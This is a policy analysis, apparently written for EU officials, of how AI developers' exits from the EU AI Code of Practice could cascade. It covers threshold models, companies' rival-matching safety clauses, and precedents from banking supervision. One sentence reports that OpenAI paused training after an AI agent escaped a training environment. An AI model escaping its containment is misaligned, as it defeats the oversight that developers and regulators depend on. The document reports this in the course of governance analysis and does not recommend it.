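The Code survives one exit, but once a second developer leaves, a third and a fourth also gain by leaving. The last one stays because it gets all the cautious customers. If those customers brought in €30 million instead of €12 million, staying would pay in every row and no other developer would follow the first. Customers have so far shown little interest in which developers have signed, so €12 million is probably closer to reality.

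### How one exit can set off others

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would end with one rioter, even though the other 99 thresholds are unchanged.

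Five fictional developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a threshold is the number of others that must leave the Code before a developer will. Ash leaves whatever the others do. Birch then leaves because one developer is out, Cedar because two are, and Elm and Fir follow. If Birch's threshold were 2 instead, only Ash would leave, because each of the others would need at least two developers to have left first.

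The two cases differ only in Birch's threshold. This difference matters to an official who can persuade only one company to stay, because with the first set of thresholds the result depends on which company that is.

| Developer the official persuades to stay | Developers that still leave |
|---|---|
| Ash | None |
| Birch | Ash |
| Cedar | Ash and Birch |
| Elm | Ash, Birch and Cedar |
| Fir | Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm |

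Once Ash has gone, the official would do better to concentrate on Birch than on Fir, even if Birch is small and Fir has the most capable models. If Birch stays, Fir never reaches its threshold. Concentrating on Fir would keep Fir but lose the other four.

The second set of thresholds is less secure than it looks. Suppose Ash has left and Fir, the most loyal member, then drops out for an unrelated reason, such as a takeover. With two developers out, Birch and Cedar leave, then Elm follows, and the Code has no members left.

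Officials can't observe a company's threshold directly, and the company has reason to exaggerate how ready it is to leave, but its past conduct gives a lower limit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have remained signatories while Meta stayed out, so none of them seems to have a threshold of one, at least if they regard Meta as a serious competitor. This doesn't show whether any of them would leave after a second exit. Under the disinformation code, the remaining platforms cut their commitments by 31% after Twitter left, but the code's new legal status explains the cut at least as well as Twitter's example does.

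A signatory that quietly stops following the Code doesn't add to the count of exits until others find out. If an investigation exposed three such signatories, the others would learn of three exits on the same day.

### Why some may stay while others free-ride

Economists have a more hopeful model from the study of cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues asked why a cartel survives when firms outside it enjoy the high price without limiting their own output. They called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A member may stay because its departure would shrink the cartel and lower the price it receives. Scott Barrett applied the idea to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

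For AI developers, the shared benefit might be the industry's reputation. Suppose each signatory spends €10 million a year on extra safety work. Each signatory's work makes a scandal less likely, which is worth €4 million to each of the five developers, including those outside the Code. The signatories continue only while the group gains more from each member's work than the €10 million it costs. That takes at least three signatories, who together gain €12 million from each member's work, whereas two would gain only €8 million.

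| Signatories | Yearly gain of each signatory | Yearly gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €10 million | |
| 4 | €6 million | €16 million |
| 3 | €2 million | €12 million |
| 2 or fewer | None, because the work stops | None |

With five signatories, leaving raises a developer's profit from €10 million to €16 million. With four, leaving raises it from €6 million to €12 million. With three, a departure would end the arrangement and cut the leaver's profit from €2 million to zero, so no one else leaves.

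Barrett found that treaties tend to keep many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating. The same would happen in the example if the safety work cost €19 million instead of €10 million. The work would then be worthwhile only if all five developers took part, so all five would stay, but each would gain only €1 million. A full list of signatories may therefore mean that the Code achieves little beyond what the companies would do without it.

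The two models lead to different advice. In Granovetter's model, keeping one well-chosen company from leaving can save the Code. In the coalition model, if the official pays an outsider to join the three signatories, one of the original three now gains by leaving, so the payment doesn't increase the number of signatories.

Which model fits probably depends on the safety measure. Tests that delay a launch put a signatory behind its rivals, so each exit makes the next more likely. Work that protects the whole industry's reputation encourages free-riding, but only until the remaining members fear that the work will collapse. In the coalition model, signatories can simply stop the work, but the AI Act would still require much of it from developers that leave.

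### Matching clauses in the companies' safety policies

Some developers have published part of their own threshold for following. Their safety policies include a matching clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) contains the clearest example. If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out.

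Under the same document, rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticeable way. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The conditions on the matching clause don't apply to that judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, works in a similar way. Under the framework, if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing one more probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on such a comparison. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside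 accountability.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists Meta among the twelve companies with published policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta's February 2025 framework indirectly ties a model's risk level to what rivals release. It reserves the highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below that level because a competitor had released something equally dangerous.

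#### Anthropic's change of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

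The company's reason was that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor cites an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its rivals do. Its promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

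- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily delay.

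The last of these can raise standards, which OpenAI's clause can't. But the second depends on the word "all". If one developer with a highly capable model leaves the Code and stops publishing evidence of its safety, Anthropic may no longer have the evidence that would oblige it to delay, even if that developer is as careful as before.

Missing evidence has the opposite effect under OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must confirm that a rival lacks safeguards before relaxing its own, so if it can't find out, its safeguards stay in place. An official who wants to limit the effect of an exit should therefore try to keep the departing developer's safety evidence public.

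Anthropic also made it harder for itself to justify a release by pointing to rivals. If it believes the industry's overall risk is high and justifies a release partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to promote regulation. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances.

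#### OpenAI's revisions in autumn 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it specified suitable safeguards.

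On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. No rewritten framework was publicly known by early December, so the April 2025 clause was still the company's latest known rule on rivals. When the new version appears, an official should check whether it keeps the clause's conditions, especially the promise to acknowledge a change publicly.

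Meanwhile OpenAI was asking its rivals to restrain themselves too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

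OpenAI also restrained itself without waiting for an agreement. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. A developer worried about its own models can therefore pause alone, even if its policy would let it cite a rival as a reason not to.

### Whether the Code lets a signatory consider its rivals

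The Code has no matching clause. Signatories may study the capabilities of other models on the market when they gather information about a risk. But each signatory must decide whether the risk from its own model is acceptable, and the Code doesn't list a rival's carelessness as a reason to accept more risk.

The Code encourages comparison with the best developers. Its first commitment calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a requirement to meet and exceed best practice. One careless rival doesn't lower that standard, but if the most careful developers left and stopped publishing their methods, the AI Office would have more trouble establishing what the state of the art is.

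Rivals can still have some influence on a signatory's safeguards, because signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Google has signed the whole Code, and its framework openly takes other companies' models into account. A signatory that relaxed a safeguard because of a rival's model would have to tell the AI Office and defend the decision. The Office could then ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable regardless of what the rival had done.

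The companies' voluntary policies can't override their legal duties either. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks that fall under EU and Californian law. A signatory can therefore use a matching clause to lower its standards only to the level that the Code and the Act require. If it leaves the Code, it can lower them to the level that the Act alone requires.

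### The case for matching clauses

The main argument for these clauses is that a careful developer acting alone may only lose its users, and perhaps its technical lead, to a careless one. Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, handles 60 million conversations a year, with one serious misuse per 10 million. A careless rival handles 40 million, with five per 10 million. Together they have 6 + 20 = 26 serious misuses a year.

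If Norvane relaxes a costly safeguard and its misuse rate doubles, total misuses rise to 12 + 20 = 32. If it keeps the safeguard and loses users to the rival, each million conversations that move add 0.4 misuses. So keeping the safeguard is safer unless Norvane loses more than 15 million conversations, a quarter of its business.

Few safeguards are likely to cost that much. Most customers never notice a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. A year-long pause could plausibly cost a developer a quarter of its business, but Anthropic suffered no visible damage when the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks. The argument is therefore much stronger for long pauses than for ordinary safeguards. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Google DeepMind's distinguishes between the two.

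Google DeepMind makes a related argument that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. If one company guards a dangerous capability and another makes it freely available, an attacker uses the second company's model. This argument holds for misuse, provided the two models are equally capable. It is weaker for accidents, because a developer that stops monitoring its own agents adds a new danger whatever its rivals do.

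### The case against them

The trouble with several developers having such clauses is that one exit can lower all their standards at once. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%.

One developer then leaves the Code and drops its safeguards, which raises its chance to 4% and the total to 7.8%. If the other four respond by relaxing until each has a 3% chance, the total reaches 15.0%, even though each of them is still safer than the one that left. The exit itself added 2.9 percentage points, and the responses added another 7.2.

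Each company could defend its own decision. The first to relax would raise the total only from 7.8% to 9.6%, which it might call a small increase. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent the cascade only if OpenAI considered how other companies with similar clauses would respond.

These clauses also let the company decide whether its own excuse is valid. It benefits from concluding that a rival is careless, and it usually lacks good information about the rival. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether its competitor commitments apply.

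On balance, a clause is easier to defend if it requires public notice and outside approval and covers only precautions whose value depends on what other developers do. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulatory input. That gives them a reason to support a common rule, and officials can cite the remark if either company considers leaving such a rule.

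### When the leading developer leaves

The most capable developer's exit usually does more damage than a smaller one's, partly because the leader accounts for more of the risk. Suppose the leader accounts for half of the total risk from five developers and the smallest for 5%. If leaving doubles a developer's risk, the leader's exit raises the total by 50% and the smallest developer's by 5%. If only the leader's models can cause a new danger, the leader accounts for all of that risk. A smaller developer can still pose the greater danger if it releases the weights of a fairly capable model without safeguards.

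The leader also has more influence on the others. Granovetter's model counts every person equally, but competitors are likely to care more about the leader. Suppose the five developers have the safer thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and Ash, as the leader, counts as two. When Ash leaves, Birch and Cedar reach their threshold at once, and Elm and Fir follow. All five developers leave, whereas only Ash left under the same thresholds when each developer counted equally.

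The matching clauses also depend on how capable the rival's models are. OpenAI's applies only if the rival's system reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level of capability. Google DeepMind compares its models with similarly capable ones, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether rivals have highly capable models. A careless leader could therefore affect all three companies, but a careless small developer with weaker models would probably not lead any of them to lower its standards.

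But the leader has the weakest excuse for relaxing, since a company that is clearly ahead can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead reflects this, but the promise applies only while the company believes its lead is significant.

The regulator also loses more information when the leader leaves. The leader is usually the first to discover what a new generation of models can do, as OpenAI was when it rated Astra Critical. If rivals reach the same level six months later, the leader's early report gives the AI Office six months to decide what to ask them. The Office can still demand documents from a leader outside the Code, but it has to know what to ask for. It also loses the most useful comparison for judging other developers' reports.

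### Warning signs

An official can watch for signs that another developer is preparing to leave the regime too. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so one alone justifies little more than a question to the company.

| Sign | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes a promise conditional on its rivals | New versions of its safety policy | It wants to describe its existing practice more accurately |
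| A company defends a release by pointing to riskier rivals | Anthropic's risk reports, or a public notice by OpenAI | The comparison is correct |
| Reports arrive late or contain less | The AI Office's own records | The company is releasing models faster than it can document them |
| Several companies object to the same measure in similar words | Consultation replies and letters to the Commission | The measure is badly drafted |
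| A signatory asks in detail how to prove compliance without the Code | Its lawyers' questions to the AI Office | It is getting routine legal advice |
| Staff who handle EU compliance leave and the company doesn't replace them | Job advertisements and professional networks | It is reorganising or cutting costs |

Changes to safety policies are the easiest to track, but they are frequent. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its changelog describes what changed, so an official can check each update in an hour or two. Google DeepMind hasn't promised to announce when a rival's conduct influences a release, so the official would have to ask whether it influenced a particular one.

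The riskiest moment may be the next update of the Code, when the Commission will invite every signatory to sign again. When companies leave one at a time, the official has time between departures to talk to the company most likely to follow. At an update, all the companies decide at about the same time, based on what they expect the others to do, so a rumour that two large developers will refuse could make a third refuse. The official should therefore ask each company about its intentions well before the deadline, starting with those that seem to have the lowest thresholds.

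## The precedent of banks that could leave or change their supervisor

Financial regulators have dealt with exits for decades, and some firms have found it much easier to leave than others. Wall Street's investment banks could leave a supervision programme at any time. American commercial banks can change supervisors. The banks that contributed to the Libor interest rate wanted to stop and had to wait more than four years. An American stockbroker that leaves its self-regulatory body must stop dealing with the public.

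### Wall Street's voluntary supervisor

Before 2004 no American authority supervised the five large independent investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, oversaw their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no statutory power over the parent companies. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which the parents could choose to join.

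The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit requested by a senator after Bear Stearns collapsed, reports that a bank's broker-dealer could calculate its required capital with the bank's own models, which gave it better terms than the standard rule. In return, the parent let the SEC examine the whole group. The parent also had to report its capital under the Basel standards, the international rules for banks, and hold enough cash to survive a year without new unsecured loans.

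The American programme was voluntary, but EU law gave the banks another reason to join. An American group without a group-wide supervisor at home faced significant restrictions on its European business.

The banks could have chosen the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as their group supervisor instead. In January 2008, Fed staff asked nine firms, four of which had chosen the SEC, about their choice. According to Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011), the main reason firms gave for avoiding the Fed was the "comprehensiveness" of its supervision compared with that of the SEC and the Office of Thrift Supervision.

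All five banks left the programme in 2008, though not in protest at its demands. JP Morgan bought Bear Stearns in March with central bank support. On 15 September Lehman filed for bankruptcy and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to come under its supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme.

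#### Whether the right to leave was the fault

Cox blamed the programme's design. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' right to withdraw had weakened the programme's perceived mandate, and with it the SEC's influence. This explanation also suited him, because it put the original fault on Congress, which had never given the SEC authority over the parent companies.

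The auditors found that the SEC had seen many of the dangers at Bear Stearns and done little about them. SEC staff knew that the bank's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, and that the team checking its mortgage risks was short of people and expertise. They did not try to get the bank to cut its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them.

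The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, agreed in 2011 that the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, told Congress that the SEC could have used the programme to force Lehman to act, according to Courthouse News. In *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report*, Cox's successor, Schapiro (2010), called the programme "classic regulatory arbitrage", meaning that firms could pick the supervisor that suited them. But she also said it had been understaffed and badly managed from the start. When it ended, it had about 21 people, ten of whom monitored the banks.

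Cox's argument has some force, because the SEC's own officials disagreed about how much they could demand. The auditors wrote that parent companies had to keep their capital above 10% of risk-weighted assets. The division that ran the programme replied that the parents only had to report the figure. A supervisor will find it hard to enforce a rule against a bank that can leave if its own officials disagree about whether the rule exists.

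Still, a bank that left would have lost its lighter capital treatment and perhaps some of its European business, unless another supervisor took it on. The SEC therefore had more bargaining power than it used. It didn't demand that Bear Stearns cut its mortgage holdings, so it can't have learned whether a bank would leave over such a demand.

A compulsory programme might have failed too. Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements but still collapsed. Cox (2010) noted that the programme used the Basel standards and the Federal Reserve's definition of a well-capitalised bank. Supervisors applied much the same standards to Citigroup, which had no right to opt out, and the Inquiry Commission criticised them for failing to control the bank.

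The SEC also relied on figures the banks supplied. Lehman reported a pool of about $41 billion in readily available money, but more than $15 billion of it was already pledged to others. The reported pool fell to $1.4 billion within a week. An assessor who has only a developer's own gap analysis is in a similar position.

Cox's complaint fits the American agreements on AI testing better than it fits the Code, which is backed by the AI Act. But the SEC's experience is still a warning for the AI Office. If officials fear that a developer will leave, they may ask less of signatories before any of them does, and the public would see no departures or disputes.

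### Countrywide's change of supervisor

An American bank partly chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, the licence under which it operates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks with a federal charter.

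In November 2006, shortly before the housing crash, Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, announced that it would change supervisors by exchanging its bank's national charter for a savings charter. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported that the company said it wanted one regulator instead of two, and that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) put the assets involved at $88.9 billion and reported that some people considered the new regulator more tolerant.

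Countrywide had disagreements with its old supervisors, according to the Inquiry Commission. The OCC was looking more closely at how the company valued the homes it lent against. The Federal Reserve disliked option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Countrywide announces the switch |
| 6 December 2006 | It applies to the OTS |
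| 5 March 2007 | The OTS approves, with conditions |
| 12 March 2007 | The bank converts to a savings charter |
| 1 July 2008 | Bank of America buys Countrywide |

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) took three months to approve Countrywide's application. *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) records that the OTS received comments from the Federal Reserve and the OCC before deciding, and that it imposed numerous conditions. The old supervisors could therefore warn the new one, but the OTS made the decision and stood to gain a very large client.

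Under its former supervisors, Countrywide had to record a loss at once when it eased the terms of a loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid recording the loss if it showed that the property was still worth enough, according to HousingWire. Countrywide eased the terms of about 2,000 loans in June 2007, roughly double the monthly level of a year earlier.

Lower capital requirements can be worth much more than the cost of changing a charter. Suppose a new supervisor lets a bank with $88.9 billion in assets hold capital equal to 8% of those assets instead of 9%. That frees $889 million. If the bank can earn 10% on it, the switch is worth about $89 million a year.

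The change of supervisor probably didn't cause Countrywide's downfall, since the company had made many of its risky loans before March 2007. The change may have delayed when the company had to admit its losses. By the time the housing market made those losses obvious, the supervisors that had raised objections were no longer in charge.

#### The end of the Office of Thrift Supervision

The OTS depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it lost income whenever one left. *Neglect and Inaction*, a 2009 report by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and hesitated to act in case they switched supervisors. The group was campaigning for a new consumer agency, so it had an interest in finding fault with the existing ones, but the incentive it described was real.

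Washington Mutual, a savings bank with assets of about $300 billion, failed under OTS supervision in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on late action caused by inconsistent oversight from the OTS and the FDIC.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC took over its work, and the office closed that October. Dodd-Frank left healthy banks free to change their charters, but it generally stops a bank from doing so while it is under a formal enforcement order, unless its old and new supervisors have a plan to deal with the problem.

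Nothing similar stops a signatory from leaving the AI Code while the AI Office is questioning it.

### How much two supervisors can differ under the same rules

A bank gains by switching supervisors only if the new one would treat it differently. Differences between supervisors are hard to measure because banks choose their supervisors. If banks under a lenient supervisor fail more often, the leniency may have caused the failures, or risky banks may have chosen that supervisor.

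*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying banks that can't choose their next examiner. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The study compared the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

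| Change in a bank's rating | Share made by federal examiners | Share made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades at members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at other state-chartered banks | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were clearly harsher than state examiners, though both applied the same rules to the same banks. State examiners reversed some of the federal downgrades. After a federal inspection, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Lending grew at the same pace under both, so the stricter examiners didn't visibly reduce the supply of credit.

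Leniency seems to have done harm. States where the gap between the two was wider had more bank failures. A bank was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later if its gap was one standard deviation wider than average. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble, because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random.

The study also tested why state examiners were more lenient. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, presumably because they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. Examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks. State examiners were,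 however, more lenient with larger banks, which pay them higher fees.

The sample excludes the largest banks and mostly covers fairly small ones that had received one of the two best ratings at their previous inspection, so it provides little direct evidence about a company like Countrywide. But the study shows that a bank can gain from a change of supervisor even when the law stays the same. It also found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were.

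The EU prevents this kind of choice for general-purpose AI models by giving the Commission sole power to enforce the Act's rules on them. If each member state supervised the developers based there, a French authority might be as reluctant to act against Mistral as a state examiner is to downgrade a local bank. The Commission's AI Office is less exposed to local pressure. It can still be inconsistent over time or between companies, and the study's results on training and experience suggest that an understaffed office would tend to be too lenient.

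### The banks that wanted to leave Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each morning a panel of banks submitted figures. The administrator discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter, then averaged the rest. Loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

In 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays £290 million for manipulating its Libor submissions, and other banks soon faced larger penalties. After that, a bank had little to gain from being on a panel, since it received no payment for its figures and could face fines or lawsuits over them. Many banks left the panel for Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro, which shrank from more than 40 members to about 20. Each departure gave the remaining submissions more weight, which made staying less attractive.

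The banks also had fewer and fewer transactions to base their rates on. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that about a dozen banks submitted a rate for one version of Libor every working day. Together, he said, those banks had made only 15 transactions in all of 2016 that could have supported it.

Bailey didn't want banks to keep guessing indefinitely, but a sudden end to Libor would have left millions of contracts without an interest rate. He proposed a fixed end date instead. In November 2017 the FCA announced that all 20 panel banks had agreed to keep submitting rates until the end of 2021.

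The FCA could also compel banks to contribute to a critical benchmark under the EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which applied in the UK from January 2018. This power was originally limited to two years, which would have run out well before the end of 2021, so the FCA needed the agreement to cover the whole period. But the banks knew that if one of them broke the agreement, the FCA could force that bank to keep contributing.

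The panels kept running until the agreed date. Most versions of Libor ended on 31 December 2021, and the main dollar panel continued until June 2023 to give older contracts more time. For contracts that still couldn't change, the administrator published temporary rates calculated from market data instead of bank submissions. The last of these rates ended in September 2024.

The agreement removed much of the danger of a chain reaction. All the banks committed themselves at the same time, so none had to worry about being among the last on a shrinking panel. They also knew when their duty would end, which made an unwelcome task easier to accept. The Code has neither feature, because its signatories have made no promise about how long they will stay.

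Compulsion suited Libor because the regulator needed only a number from each bank every morning. Even then, the FCA couldn't make a reluctant bank think hard about its number. A safety evaluation takes far more judgement, so a developer forced to stay in the Code could meet every deadline with thin reports. The AI Office also has less need for the power to keep developers in the Code, given what it can already demand under the Act.

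### Brokers that cannot leave FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers. Its members fund it, and the SEC supervises it. Federal law requires almost every broker-dealer that serves the public to be a member, so a firm that resigns or is expelled has to stop serving the public as a broker-dealer.

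FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the two main self-regulatory bodies for brokers merged their work. It was the main regulator of about 5,000 broker-dealers in 2008, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. By 2023 it had about 3,300 member firms. Many of the others had merged or closed, but some had avoided membership by changing their business to investment advice, which FINRA doesn't oversee. Investment advisers register with the SEC or a state instead. Compulsory membership therefore covers only firms whose business meets the legal definition of a broker-dealer.

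Like the OTS, FINRA is funded by its members' fees, but brokers can't switch to a competing body, so FINRA has less reason to be lenient to keep them. It could still be lenient because people from the industry sit on its board, which is partly why the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

Expulsion is a very severe punishment when membership is compulsory. In a case brought by the Utah broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA couldn't expel a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court worried that the firm might be out of business before anyone could correct a mistake. A code that a company can leave freely needs fewer such protections.

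A developer's position under the Code is almost the reverse, because it can sell models in the EU without signing. The Commission has never had to decide what expulsion from the Code would mean. Some proposals for licensing AI developers would put them in a position closer to a broker's. The industry-run AI regulator under discussion in Washington would resemble FINRA only if the law required developers to belong to it.

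### Banks that threatened to move their headquarters

Large banks can also put pressure on a supervisor by threatening to move their headquarters, because the country where a bank is headquartered usually sets the capital rules for the whole group. Unlike in the market withdrawals discussed earlier, a bank that moved would keep most of its customers.

HSBC announced in April 2015 that it was reviewing whether to stay in London. The year before, it had paid about $1.1 billion under the UK's bank levy. The levy applied to its worldwide balance sheet, although most of its profit came from Asia. In July 2015 the British government announced that it would gradually cut the levy and, from 2021, charge it only on UK balance sheets. The government also added an 8% surcharge on banks' UK profits. In February 2016 HSBC's board voted unanimously to stay.

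The changes helped HSBC more than banks whose business was mainly British. The timing suggests the review had some influence, but other banks had also lobbied against the levy, and the government may have wanted to change it anyway. HSBC also had good reasons to stay that were unrelated to tax. Its most likely destination was Hong Kong, where in a crisis it would have had to rely on a much smaller economy, and ultimately on China.

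The dispute between UBS and Switzerland involves more money. After UBS took over its failing rival Credit Suisse in March 2023, it had a balance sheet about twice the size of the Swiss economy. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS should fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital at the parent bank, which would require up to $26 billion more. If that capital costs UBS six percentage points a year more than the debt it would replace, the rule would cost it

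$26 billion × 0.06 = $1.56 billion a year.

UBS called the proposal disproportionate. In the autumn of 2025, newspapers reported that its chairman, Colm Kelleher, had discussed a possible move of the bank to the United States with members of the Trump administration. UBS said publicly that it wanted to remain a global bank based in Switzerland. The Swiss government opened a formal consultation that September and planned for the new rules to take effect in 2028 at the earliest, with several more years to phase them in. In December 2025, a group of Swiss lawmakers proposed a compromise that would let UBS meet part of the requirement with cheaper bonds.

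Moving would be slow and expensive for UBS. It would need a new home supervisor and shareholder approval, and it might lose wealthy clients who chose it because it is Swiss. But even a costly move could eventually pay for itself if it saved UBS $1.56 billion a year. The difference between the June 2025 proposal and the requirement that takes effect will be a better measure of the threat's value than whether UBS moves.

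### What held the banks that AI developers lack

The financial cases suggest several conditions that make it hard for a firm to leave, and most of them are missing for AI developers.

| Condition | Example from finance | A frontier developer in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs a licence or membership to do business | Brokers and FINRA | Needs neither to sell a model |
| The firm may need emergency money from a public body | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2008 | Has no comparable need |
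| Another market requires supervision at home | The EU's rule for American investment banks | No large market is known to require a signature on the Code |
| An authority can make the firm stay | The Libor panels | Can leave the Code at any time, but not the Act's duties |
| The firm can't choose another supervisor | Brokers since 2007 | Has only the AI Office for its models |

In the last row, the AI Office has an advantage under the Act that the SEC lacked when it supervised the investment banks. The missing licence matters because a developer can release a model without first getting permission, and the Commission then has to find a problem and justify each restriction. A bank needs permission before it opens, so its supervisor can ask for changes while the bank is waiting.

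The need for emergency money may be the most important difference. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so even a solvent bank can run out of cash within days if its lenders lose confidence. Only a central bank can reliably lend enough to save it. Some firms had been avoiding the Federal Reserve's thorough supervision, but in the panic of September 2008 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under it because access to public support mattered more to them than lighter rules.

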